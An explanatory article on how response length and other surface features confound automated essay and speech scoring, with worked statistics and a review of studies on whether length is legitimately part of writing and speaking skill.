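# Length and other surface confounds in automated writing and speech scoring, and how scores are audited for them

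## Automated scoring of writing and speech, and what a surface confound is

Automated scoring is the grading of essays and spoken answers by computer. The program, called a scorer, gives each response a number on the scale that human graders use, often 1 to 6. Developers usually build or check scorers using human grades, which tend to rise with the length of the response. A scorer can therefore agree well with human graders even though its scores follow word count more closely than writing quality. An audit for this problem measures how much the scores depend on surface features, which are features a computer can measure without understanding the answer, such as word count, average word length and seconds of speech.

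Several large tests use automated scorers. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) reported that the Pearson Test of English graded essays with no human grader. Educational Testing Service (ETS) used an automated score alongside a human one for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. One reason to keep a human grader is that students find ways to fool the program, such as repeating the same paragraph. Some scorers give one overall grade (holistic scoring), and others give a separate grade for each criterion, such as content or grammar (analytic scoring).

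### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest kind of automated scorer counts features of a text and gives each count a weight. Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut began work on one in December 1964. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani report that his 1966 article used 32 features to score 276 essays by high-school students, and that the program's grades correlated at 0.65 with the average human grade, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, a slightly later paper by Page that gives 272 essays and 30 features, describes the procedure. At least four teachers graded each essay. Page's group guessed which countable properties might go with the grades, clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program counted the properties. A regression then chose the weights that brought the weighted sum of the counts as close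 as possible to the teachers' grades. The program could then use those weights to score a new essay without a teacher.

Page used the word *trin* for a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as the aptness of the word choice. Computers of the time usually could not measure trins, so the program relied on what Page called *proxes*, measurable approximations such as the proportion of uncommon words. In Page's table, average word length correlated with the grades at 0.51, the number of commas at 0.34 and essay length at 0.32. Commas don't make writing good, but they accompany good writing often enough to help predict grades, and at this stage Page wanted only to reproduce the grades. When he took weights from 138 essays and applied them to 138 others, the program was hard to tell from the four human judges, with correlations between any two of the five ranging from 0.44 to 0.61.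 Education Week (1995), reporting on a later version of the program, explained the idea using essay length, which can stand in for what raters are looking for because they tend to give longer essays higher scores. ETS's e-rater for essays and its SpeechRater for speech take the same general approach.

A neural network does not use the list of features. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, describe two designs for grading learners of English. One feeds a transcript of the answer to a text network, and the other feeds the sound wave to an audio network. The standard training method adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average squared difference between its output and the human grade. Length can still affect the score even though nobody enters the word count, because a longer answer is a longer input.

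Feature regressions and neural networks are trained scorers, so they need human-graded answers before they can grade anything. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) reports that they usually need hundreds or thousands of graded essays for a single essay question. A large language model (LLM), a general-purpose text system that follows written instructions, can score zero-shot, using a rubric that describes what each grade requires instead of graded examples. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) told 22 models to act as an expert essay rater, gave them the official rubric and an essay, and asked for a whole-number score from 1 to 6 with a reason. An LLM can also score each criterion separately. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), the researchers submitted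 each Estonian exam essay nine times, once for each rubric category.

### From a recording to a set of numbers

Speech needs some preparation first. A speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript and attaches to each word the times at which it starts and ends, often with a figure for how confident the recogniser is in the word. The timing measures follow from those times. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, set the threshold for a pause at 250 milliseconds of silence and computed five measures:

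- the share of the time that is silent
- the average number of words between pauses
- words per second, pauses included
- the rate of long pauses
- the recogniser's confidence, as a rough sign of how intelligible the speaker is

For example, a 60-second recording might contain 80 words and nine pauses between words, totaling 20 seconds. The speaking time is then 40 seconds, and a third of the recording is silent. The pauses divide the words into ten runs averaging eight words each, and the speech rate is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3 words per second. If the recording is of a conversation, as Uehara's were, the interviewer's words must be removed before these measures are calculated.

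The length of a spoken response can mean its word count or its speaking time. Gao and colleagues measured both, taking the word count from the transcript and the speaking time from a program that marks where in the audio someone is talking. On their test recordings, word count correlated with the human grades at 0.66 and speaking time at 0.45. The two measures correlated imperfectly with each other, at 0.66, since a fast speaker fits more words into the same time.

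### Construct and confound

The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a US professional body, defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure. One example is the ability to argue in written English. Anything that affects scores but is not part of the construct is construct-irrelevant.

Suppose two students argue that the school day should start later. They make the same two points, support them equally well and write equally correct English. One essay is 250 words long and the other is 500, because the second student restates each point and repeats the background. If the construct is the ability to argue, the two essays deserve the same grade, and any extra marks for the longer one are construct-irrelevant.

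Such pairs are rare in a real pile of essays. Students who argue well also tend to write more, so a program that only counted words would put many of the essays in roughly the right order. This makes length a confound, meaning a feature that varies with the skill, so that a score may depend on the feature while appearing to measure the skill. Only cases where length and skill don't match, like the pair above, show which one the score depends on.

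Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two ways a test score can go wrong. It can reflect things outside the construct, as when padding raises the score. It can also leave out part of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Page's early programs are a clear example, since by his own account they largely ignored word order. Messick also warned that people will disagree over what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. People can disagree in the same way about whether length is irrelevant, and statistics can't settle the question.

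### Correlation, partial correlation and QWK

Four invented essays are enough to show how the three main statistics work and where they part company.

| Essay | Words | Human grade | Machine grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 400 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 400 | 4 | 3 |

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. For each essay, take the distance of the human grade from the average human grade, take the same distance for the machine grade, and multiply the two. Add up the products and divide by a quantity that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

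r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two grades, a bar marks an average, and Σ means "add up over all the essays". Both averages in the table are 2.5. The products are 2.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, which add up to 4. The squared distances from the average add up to 5 for each set of grades, so r = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Many studies, including Rangel and Davalos, Uehara, and Gao and colleagues, convert the values to ranks before calculating the correlation. This gives a Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the responses rank.

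A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two quantities when a third is held fixed. With H for the human grade, M for the machine grade and L for length, it is:

r(H,M with L fixed) = [r(H,M) − r(H,L) × r(M,L)] ÷ √[(1 − r(H,L)²) × (1 − r(M,L)²)]

In the table, each set of grades correlates with length at √0.8, or about 0.89. The numerator of the partial correlation is therefore 0.8 − 0.8, and the partial correlation is 0. The machine grades put the two short essays in the same order as the human grades, but the two long essays in the opposite order, so among essays of equal length the machine grades on balance don't predict the human ones. The 0.8 correlation between human and machine grades comes entirely from both sets grading long essays above short ones.

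Real scorers are rarely as bad as that. Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight LLMs on 1,000 American school essays. Holding length fixed lowered the median correlation with human grades from 0.53 to 0.36, but every model's correlation stayed above zero. Length therefore accounted for some of the agreement, and a good part of it had another source. A drop like this does not prove that a scorer is faulty, because better writers may write more when they have more to say. In that case, holding length fixed removes some of the effect of skill along with the effect of padding.

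Correlation has a blind spot of its own, because it ignores the level of the grades. Add one point to every machine grade in the table and r is still 0.8. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the standard measure of agreement in essay scoring, does register the shift:

QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) ÷ Σ(w × E), with w = (i − j)² ÷ (K − 1)²

The sums run over every combination of a human grade i and a machine grade j. O is the number of essays with that combination, E is the number expected if the same grades were shuffled at random among the essays, and K is the number of grades on the scale. The weight w grows with the square of the gap between i and j. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) explains that this is because a 5 in place of a 6 is a far smaller error than a 0 in place of a 6. With squared gaps, the larger error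 counts 36 times as much.

The squared gaps in the table are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which total 2. Pairing every human grade with every machine grade gives an average squared gap of 2.5, or 10 over four essays. The divisor (K − 1)² appears in both sums and cancels, so QWK = 1 − 2 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Adding one point to each machine grade raises the totals to 6 and 14 and lowers QWK to 0.57.

Rangel and Davalos drew their essays from ASAP 2.0, for which they cite a QWK of 0.745 between human graders and 0.78 to 0.80 for trained scorers. Their best downloadable LLM reached 0.60 with no graded examples, and Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model, reached 0.75 on a smaller set of 50 essays. Cruder measures can make a scorer look better than it is. The downloadable models came within one point of the human grade on 82 to 95% of essays, but 85% of the essays had a human grade of 2, 3 or 4, so giving every essay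 a 3 would have come within one point on all of those. QWK is less prone to this problem, but *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out that it also shifts with the distribution of the grades and the definition of the scale, so values from different tests are hard to compare.

### Human grades as target and yardstick

No instrument measures skill in argument directly, so developers of trained scorers use human grades. They train the scorer to predict those grades, then test it by comparing its scores with human grades on new answers. A zero-shot LLM scorer needs no grades for training, but researchers still judge it by its agreement with human grades.

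Human grades are a rough standard for judging automated scores. In an archive Uehara used, about 80 trained raters had graded each of 140 short speeches for fluency. Two raters' grades correlated at 0.39 on average, and a single rater's grades correlated with the average of all the raters at 0.62. Uehara's scorer, which combines the five measures with an LLM's judgement of fluency, correlated with that average at 0.82, which was closer than 81% of the individual raters. In the literature, "better than a human grader" usually means closer to the average of many graders than a single grader is.

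Graders also differ over what they are grading. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe a 1961 study in which Paul Diederich and colleagues asked 53 readers from different professions to sort 300 student essays by merit, without defining merit. The readers fell into five groups, which gave priority to ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. Modern rubrics grew out of findings like these and narrow the differences, but a grade still combines several judgements, and no one can tell from the number alone how much each one counted.

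That is why agreement cannot show that a scorer measures the right thing. Two graders can give the same grades for different reasons. In the French language-certification study *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), the scorers beat human raters on every measure of agreement. But on the essays where raters agreed least, the scorers still relied on linguistic features, while the humans seemed to use other information too. Grades can also match because the graders share a fault, such as giving too much credit for length. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* warns that agreement statistics cannot establish how much inaccuracy a set of ratings contains, or what type.

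Messick argued that, for any test, a correlation with an outside criterion cannot by itself justify a score, because the criterion must be justified too. In essay scoring, the criterion is the human grade. If the graders gave extra marks for padding, a scorer that also rewards padding gets a higher QWK than one that ignores it.

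## Deciding whether essay length is part of the skill

An auditor who finds that a program's scores rise with essay length can't yet tell whether anything is wrong, because longer essays may be better. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) sets out two explanations for why human graders give longer essays higher grades. The "appropriate heuristic" assumption is that length is a fair sign of skill, because ideas need room and fluent writers write more in half an hour. The "judgment bias" assumption is that graders reward length regardless of what the words achieve. The two can both be true of the same set of essays, and either would lead to higher grades for longer essays.

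### How closely grades follow length

*Wordiness*, a 2005 paper by Donald Powers of ETS, reviewed the research on response length. According to Fleckenstein and colleagues, most of the studies it covered found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and score.

The best-known dispute concerned the SAT, an American college admissions test that gained a 25-minute essay in March 2005. Two readers graded each essay, and their grades added up to a score from 2 to 12. After looking at a small number of essays used to train the readers, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told a reporter that anyone who graded the essays by length, without reading them, would be right more than 90% of the time. *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, a study by Kobrin, Deng and Shaw for the College Board, which runs the SAT, covered 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. Word count correlated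 with the score at 0.62 overall, and at between 0.57 and 0.68 on each of the six essay questions.

Researchers often square a correlation like this and call the result the share of the variance that length explains. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and word count explained 39% of it in the SAT essays. That is a lot for a feature that anyone can count without reading, but much less than Perelman's remark suggests. Guessing each score from the word count would typically be off by about 1.4 points, compared with about 1.7 for guessing the average score every time. One essay scored 11 with only 220 words, when the average length was 290.

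Kobrin and colleagues also checked the common student belief that reaching the second page of the answer sheet helps. Essays that reached it averaged 7.4, and the others averaged 5.3. Word count explained most of that gap, but with word count held fixed, the averages still differed, at 7.2 and 6.5. Large handwriting fills pages without adding ideas, so the remaining gap may mean that readers were influenced by how much space an essay filled. This is weak evidence, because the adjustment assumes that every extra word adds the same amount to the score, and students who reached the second page may have differed in other ways.

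The relation is at least as strong in the 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays that Rangel and Davalos used. Human grades correlated with length at 0.73 overall, and at 0.58 to 0.80 depending on the essay question. The average grade, on a scale of 1 to 6, rose from 1.88 in the shortest fifth of the essays to 4.07 in the longest fifth.

The correlation between length and grade is much lower in some other essay collections. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 in ASAP 2.0, which has holistic grades, but only 0.37 in DREsS and 0.18 in ELLIPSE, which have analytic grades and contain essays by learners of English. Length varied more in those two collections than in ASAP 2.0, so a narrow range of lengths doesn't explain the lower correlations. But the writers, tasks and scoring all differed, so the comparison can't show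 which of these explains the difference. A study of primary-school writing that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite suggests that the correlation depends on the scoring criterion. Length correlated at 0.62 with overall quality and with a rating of meaning and communication, but at only 0.09 with correct grammar and spelling.

### Room for ideas, fluency and padding

The College Board defended the SAT essay by arguing that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, and that graders are supposed to reward development. On this account, graders don't reward length itself, and better essays are longer because they contain more.

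A strong correlation between length and score can arise even when graders don't reward length as such. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which AI models graded short answers against lists of criteria. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 for the six graders, but they also covered more of the criteria. The answers came from two AI models, one of which wrote about 2.3 times as much as the other. Its extra length didn't bring extra coverage, and the two models' average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. Human graders reading whole essays may behave differently.

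If a test is meant to measure command of a foreign language, a longer essay written in the same time is some evidence of that command, because fluent writers can produce more text. Hsieh and Ohta (2026), in *Second Language Writing Processes in the TOEFL iBT® Test*, explain that finding vocabulary and building sentences takes more effort in a second language because these steps are less automatic. A learner who struggles with them has less attention left for the argument and writes less of it before time runs out. Deane (2014), in *Using Writing Process and Product Features to Assess Writing Quality*, found that typing in long bursts with only short pauses was one of the features that helped to predict the quality of the writing.

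Some length has nothing to do with ideas or fluency. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied "shell language", ready-made framing sentences that fit almost any essay topic. A student can memorise a few of these beforehand and add a hundred words without saying anything about the question. Training graders may not remove the reward for such padding. In two studies cited by Fleckenstein and colleagues, experienced graders' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did. Experience could be teaching graders to reward bulk or to recognise well-developed ideas.

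### Does a short time limit create the problem?

In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman argues that the strong relation between length and score is largely a product of short tests. He combined figures from College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and his own writing tests at MIT. When students had 25 minutes, length explained 40 to 60% of the variance in scores. With an hour it explained about 20%, and with 72 hours 10% or less. He argues that when students must write at once about something they have hardly considered, little besides length distinguishes their essays, so whoever writes most scores highest.

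Perelman also objects to the task itself, because employers don't ask employees to write a well-organised response, within 25 minutes, to the statement that failure is necessary for success. Writing tasks at college and at work usually concern a subject the writer knows and come with an expected length. In Perelman's experience, longer papers within that range are on the whole no better than shorter ones.

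Length predicted scores much less well when students had 72 hours than when they had 25 minutes, but those figures also come from different students, questions and graders. Perelman's most extreme example is a 1990 study of untimed essays for a first-year psychology course, in which length explained only 1.7% of the variance in grades. Those students had studied the subject and had a limit of 1,250 words. If most of them wrote close to the limit, their essays varied too little in length for it to predict much, whether or not the graders favored longer essays.

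A better test gives comparable writers different amounts of time on the same kind of task. *Effects of Amount of Time Allowed on the Test of Written English*, an ETS study, compared 30 minutes with 45. The extra time raised scores by a quarter to a third of a point on a six-point scale, by roughly the same amount for weaker and stronger students, and hardly changed students' relative standing. *How long should a writing task be*, from Duolingo, which sells an English test, describes a comparison of 5 minutes with 20. Writers given 20 minutes produced only twice as many words as those given 5. Scores from the two conditions were about equally consistent and agreed about equally well with results on other tests, such as IELTS.

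These results count against the idea that a tight time limit greatly changes how writers rank. They don't answer Perelman, though, because 45 minutes is still short and IELTS is also timed. People who write quickly may score higher under all of these limits but lose that advantage when everyone has three days to plan and revise.

The other reply to Perelman is that writing fluently under time pressure is part of the skill. In *A Comparison of Two TOEFL® Writing Tasks*, an ETS study, Davis and Norris treat text length and fluency as one of the features associated with writing ability. Their figures also show that graders don't award a fixed number of marks per word. The same 242 people wrote an average of 127 words in a 10-minute task and 341 in a 30-minute one, but their average scores were almost identical, at 3.66 and 3.62 out of 5. The two tasks had different instructions and rubrics,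 and graders evidently expected less from the shorter one, so the advantage of a long answer is over other answers to the same task.

Whether speed should count depends on how people will use the score. A university might reasonably want to know whether an applicant can write a competent exam answer in half an hour, but speed matters much less if it wants to know how good the applicant's coursework will be. In *New SAT*, a 2005 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, Perelman argued that the timed essay is especially hard on bilingual students, who need to revise. He thought Joseph Conrad, a native Polish speaker who spent long hours editing his English novels, would probably have received a terrible score.

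### Length and measured proficiency

Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a correlational study and an experiment, a combination Powers had recommended. The correlational study used data on 2,722 students in their eleventh school year, 894 in Germany and 1,828 in Switzerland, who took tests at the start and end of a school year. They had 30 minutes to write an essay in English on whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than knowledge of the subject, a TOEFL question of a type the test dropped in 2023. Two trained ETS graders scored each of 2,389 essays from 0 to 5. The essays averaged 311 words and ranged from 41 to 727.

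To measure English proficiency independently of the essay, the researchers combined each student's school grade in English, scores on reading and listening tests, and self-ratings of English writing ability. They reasoned that if length is a fair sign of skill, proficient students should write much longer essays, and length should add little to a prediction of scores that already accounts for proficiency.

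Proficiency and length correlated at only 0.36. (Girls also wrote slightly more than boys.) The researchers then predicted the essay scores in three ways, each time including country, gender, general cognitive ability and the time of testing:

- With proficiency, the prediction explained 38% of the variance in scores.
- With length in place of proficiency, it explained 40%.
- With both, it explained 62%, so length added 24 percentage points to what proficiency had explained.

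In the last of these predictions, an essay 82 words longer than another scored about 0.3 points higher when the two writers had the same measured proficiency and background. Fleckenstein and colleagues read this, with reservations, as support for grader bias. The reservations matter because their measure of proficiency included no test of writing, grammar or vocabulary. Two students can read and listen equally well while one is much better at planning an argument and putting it into sentences. If that student writes more and scores higher, the difference appears in the analysis as an effect of length. The 24 points may therefore reflect a good deal of writing skill as well as any reward for length.

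### Trainee teachers and the expert scores

The experiment was meant to remove that doubt by breaking the link between length and quality. Fleckenstein and colleagues took the 1,308 essays from the first study to which both ETS graders had given the same score of 2, 3 or 4. They divided them into thirds by length: up to 261 words, 262 to 318, and 319 or more. Only 15 of the long essays had a score of 2, and only 22 of the short ones had a 4. They picked five essays for each of the nine combinations of score and length, 45 in all, so that within the set a long essay was no more likely than a short one to have a high expert score.

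The graders in the experiment were 84 trainee teachers at a university in northern Germany, none of whom had graded essays of this type before. Each trainee read nine essays, one from each combination, and scored them with the same rubric that the ETS graders had used. A trainee who rewarded bulk would be expected to give the long essays higher scores. The trainees' average scores went the other way:

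| Expert score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All essays | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees broadly agreed with the experts about quality, but they gave longer essays lower marks, mainly when the essays were weak. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that trainees may see writing in a foreign language as a matter of avoiding mistakes, and a longer text usually contains more mistakes. The trainees also saw an unnatural mix of essays, with as many long weak ones as short weak ones.

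Another reading is that the trainees were right and the experts were wrong. Suppose the experts add a point to long essays. A short essay that deserves a 3 gets a 3, and a long essay that deserves a 2 also gets a 3, so the researchers treat the two as equal in quality. A trainee who grades both correctly will give the short one a 3 and the long one a 2, and will appear to be penalizing length. If the experts' scores are correct, the same two grades mean the trainee is penalizing length. The researchers can't tell which is happening, because their only measure of quality is the expert score.

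Random error in the expert scores can't easily explain the result. Long essays are usually better, so a low-scoring long essay is more likely than a low-scoring short one to have been scored too low by chance. If such errors explained the result, new graders would have scored the long essays higher.

Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They think it implausible that beginners are less biased than highly trained graders, so they conclude that the experts' preference for length is at least partly justified. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies on trusting the experts, whose judgement was in question. The first study gave some reason to doubt them, and the comparisons of experienced and novice graders don't suggest that training removes the preference for length.

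Kobrin and colleagues proposed a cleaner experiment, in which researchers write essays that use the same topic and examples and differ only in length. The researchers then don't need a grader's scores to decide which essays are equally good, but they still have to decide what to add to the longer ones. Another sentence of explanation may improve an essay, and a repeated sentence may make it worse, so they must first decide which kinds of length deserve credit.

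### Writing the decision down

An auditor also has to decide whether length is part of the skill, and should do so before looking at any scores. Afterwards, it is just as easy to interpret a correlation of 0.6 between length and score as a sign of fluency as it is to call it a reward for padding. The people responsible for the test should say how much length can legitimately influence scores on this task, and the auditor should record their answer and their reasons.

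Whether length is part of the skill depends on the task. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that an argumentative essay needs space for its reasons, while readers expect an email to be short and may find a long one rambling. There is little reason to reward length in a separate grade for spelling. The time limit also matters, because the number of words in a 30-minute essay partly reflects writing speed, and someone has to decide whether speed is part of the skill being scored.

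A target for the correlation is not enough by itself, because even human grades in the ASAP 2.0 essays followed length much more closely on some questions than on others. It is more useful to say what should happen to the grade when the length changes. For a 30-minute opinion essay in an English test for university applicants, the record might read:

> The score covers the ability to develop and support an opinion in written English within 30 minutes, so fluency counts. Extra words may raise the grade if they add a reason, an example or a needed explanation, but not if they only restate a point or add stock phrases. If two essays have the same content and equally good English, a 100-word difference in length should change the grade by no more than 0.1 points. A short essay that meets every requirement of the top grade should receive that grade.

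The 0.1 figure is invented, and another test might choose a different one. The 0.3-point difference for 82 extra words in the German and Swiss essays would not by itself break this rule, because those essays were not matched for content and some of the extra words may have added content that deserved a higher score.

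## Deciding what the length of a recording measures

For an essay, length usually means the number of words. A spoken answer can be measured by its recording duration (the length of the audio file), the speaking time within the recording, its word count or its speech rate (words per second of recording, pauses included). Anyone deciding how much length may count toward a score must specify which of these measures the decision covers.

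### Two recordings of the same duration

Suppose two learners, Ana and Ben, each submit a 60-second recording. Ana talks slowly and rarely pauses, while Ben talks quickly but is silent for a third of the time.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Recording duration | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Speaking time | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Word count | 75 | 100 |
| Speech rate (words per second of recording) | 1.25 | 1.67 |
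| Articulation rate (words per second of speaking time) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Recording duration doesn't distinguish the two speakers. A scorer that rewarded speaking time would favor Ana, and one that rewarded word count would favor Ben, though an audit might describe either as rewarding length. Articulation rate, in the last row, measures how fast a person talks, excluding pauses. Handley and Wang (2023), in *What Do the Measures of Utterance Fluency Employed in Automatic Speech Evaluation*, calculate both rates from syllables instead of words, so that speakers don't appear slow because they use long words.

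A simple equation connects these quantities:

word count = recording duration × share of the recording spent speaking × articulation rate

For Ben this is 60 × ⅔ × 2.5 = 100. A learner can therefore raise the word count by going on longer, pausing less or talking faster.

Now suppose Ben finished speaking after 45 seconds and took another 15 to find the stop button. Trimming the silence at the end raises his speech rate from 1.67 to 2.22 words per second and lowers the silent share of the recording from a third to a ninth. His word count and speaking time stay the same. An auditor who doesn't trim the ends of recordings will mistake slow reactions to the stop button for slow speech.

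### Why stronger speakers say more

Learners tend to speak more slowly than native speakers and to pause for longer at the start of an answer and before some words. In *Fluency changes with general progress in L2 proficiency*, Bernstein, Cheng and Suzuki (2011) found that the number of words per unit of time rose roughly linearly with judged proficiency among learners of both English and Spanish. Vocabulary is probably one reason. Handley and Wang tested learners separately on vocabulary, grammar and processing speed, and found that vocabulary size was the main predictor of articulation rate. Learners who know more words also have more to say, which increases their speaking time and word count.

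Recording duration can rise with proficiency for the same reason, but it also depends on things that have little to do with language. The test sets how much time a speaker has. Some recordings begin while the speaker is still thinking, and some continue after the answer has ended. Nervousness can lengthen the pauses or make a capable speaker give up early.

How much of a speaker's planning time is recorded depends on the design of the test. Learners on Speak & Improve, a free website for practising spoken English, could prepare for as long as they liked before answering, whereas Linguaskill, the Cambridge exam that the site's test was modelled on, limits thinking time. If a test started recording as soon as the question appeared, slow planning would add silence to the start of the recording.

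### What a time limit does

Suppose three learners would talk for 50, 70 and 110 seconds if nobody stopped them. With a 60-second limit, their recordings last 50, 60 and 60 seconds. With a 45-second limit, all three last 45 seconds, so we can't tell from duration who had more to say.

Speak & Improve comes close to this. *Speak & Improve Corpus 2025* (Knill, Nicholls and colleagues, 2024) describes about 315 hours of its recordings, released for research with human grades. Learners had a minute to give an opinion, another minute to describe a diagram, and up to 20 seconds for each of five questions on a topic. Dividing the hours of audio in the training set by the number of recordings gives an average of 55 seconds for the opinion, 54.5 for the diagram and 19 for the short questions. With averages this close to the limits, few answers can have been much shorter. If no opinion ran over the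 minute, for example, fewer than a quarter can have lasted under 40 seconds.

Once most speakers fill the time limit, the other measures change meaning. Speaking time becomes the limit minus the silence, so it mostly measures pausing. Word count becomes the limit multiplied by the speaking rate, so word count and speaking rate should predict grades about equally well. Their correlations with grades were close in the Speak & Improve development set, at 0.57 for word count and 0.52 for speaking rate (Raissi, Phan and colleagues, 2026, *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis*).

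Raissi and colleagues calculated each correlation within one task and then averaged over the tasks. An auditor should do the same, because a 20-second answer contains far fewer words than a 60-second one whoever is speaking, and mixing the two can hide a strong relation between length and grade within each task.

Researchers sometimes remove differences in recording duration. Handley and Wang kept only the first 60 seconds of each learner's talk, and Uehara's study of fluency scoring used only 90-second clips. Learners in those clips spoke for a median of 53.7 seconds and said a median of 84 words, and the interviewer took up some of the remaining time. Timing measures still predicted listeners' ratings well in both studies, so recording duration can't explain the relation.

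In an interview, how much one person says also depends on the other. *Speaker Role and Language Diarization for Analyzing Multilingual Interviews for Language Proficiency* (2026) found that, in interviews with older adults, the respondent's share of the talk was the best predictor of proficiency ratings among its measures of who spoke when. Average utterance length hardly mattered. Together, those measures explained only about 15 to 17% of the variance in the ratings. A respondent's large share of the talk may also be partly due to the interviewer, who may let a fluent speaker talk more.

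### Word count and speaking time in Speak & Improve

Gao and colleagues compared word count and speaking time on an evaluation set of 300 tests from the same corpus. To three decimal places, the correlations with the human grades were 0.659 and 0.450, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.655. These three figures are enough to work out the partial correlations, which are not among the published results. With word count held fixed, the correlation between speaking time and grade is:

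(0.450 − 0.659 × 0.655) ÷ √[(1 − 0.659²) × (1 − 0.655²)] = 0.018 ÷ 0.568 ≈ 0.03

With speaking time held fixed, the correlation between word count and grade is:

(0.659 − 0.450 × 0.655) ÷ √[(1 − 0.450²) × (1 − 0.655²)] = 0.364 ÷ 0.675 ≈ 0.54

Among learners who said the same number of words, those who talked for longer got much the same grades as the others. Among learners who talked for the same time, those who fitted in more words usually got higher grades. Speaking time by itself therefore seems to earn very little from human graders, and an auditor who checked only speaking time would miss most of the relation between length and grade. (A text-based scorer trained on this corpus followed word count more closely still, at 0.87.)

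The same calculation suggests why word count matters. Gao and colleagues also counted how many different words each learner used, which correlated with the grades at 0.680 and with the total word count at 0.953. The total word count correlates with the grades at only about 0.05 when the number of different words is held fixed, while the number of different words still correlates with them at about 0.23 when the total is held fixed. Graders may therefore be responding more to a wider vocabulary than to the amount said. This evidence is weak, because it depends on the very few learners who say a great deal with few different words.

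The low figure for speaking time may also partly reflect how software measures silence. Raissi and colleagues measured the silent share of each Speak & Improve recording in two ways. When they used voice detection, which marks the stretches of audio that sound like speech, the silent share had a correlation of −0.41 with the grades in the development set. When they matched the transcript to the audio sound by sound and counted the gaps, the correlation was −0.57. Gao and colleagues used voice detection to measure speaking time, though with a different program. A more exact measure might have left a partial correlation larger than their 0.03.

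### Which timing measures follow judged ability

*Diving Deep Into the Relationship Between Speech Fluency and Second Language Proficiency* (2025) pooled 71 studies from 1959 to 2023. Speaking speed correlated with proficiency at 0.55 on average, and productivity, roughly how much a learner says, at 0.38. Pausing correlated at −0.33. Repairs, such as false starts and self-corrections, correlated only weakly, at −0.11.

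Another meta-analysis, Suzuki, Kormos and Uchihara's *The Relationship Between Utterance and Perceived Fluency* (2021), pooled 22 studies and found higher average correlations with listeners' judgments of fluency: 0.76 for speech rate, 0.72 for the length of the runs between pauses, 0.62 for articulation rate and −0.59 for the frequency of pauses. Uehara cites some of these as correlations with proficiency, but fluency is narrower, so 0.76 is the wrong benchmark for a scorer of overall speaking ability.

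There is also a risk of circularity, because listeners who are told to attend to speed and pauses will naturally base their ratings on them. There is little sign in the pooled studies that this inflated the results, since the average correlation was 0.51 when researchers defined fluency for the listeners and 0.57 when they left it to intuition. Handley and Wang avoided the problem by asking eight untrained native speakers to rate how informative and comprehensible 60 Chinese learners of English were. Six timing measures together explained 60% of the variance in those ratings, though the figure may be somewhat lower for new speakers because the researchers fitted six measures to only 60 people.

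Judged fluency is also related to where pauses fall, which speaking time and speech rate don't capture. In the studies that Suzuki and colleagues pooled, the frequency of mid-clause pauses correlated with judged fluency at −0.72, compared with −0.48 for pauses between clauses. A mid-clause pause often means that the speaker is searching for a word, while a pause between clauses may only mean that the speaker is thinking.

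The evidence on articulation rate conflicts. It was one of the measures that predicted ratings in Handley and Wang's study, and the Speak & Improve figures also suggest that pace matters, since more words in the same speaking time went with higher grades. But in the conversations Uehara studied, articulation rate correlated with fluency grades at only 0.08, while run length correlated at 0.75. The difference may be due to the conversational task, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of task with the same speakers and graders, so auditors will have to check the relation on their own test.

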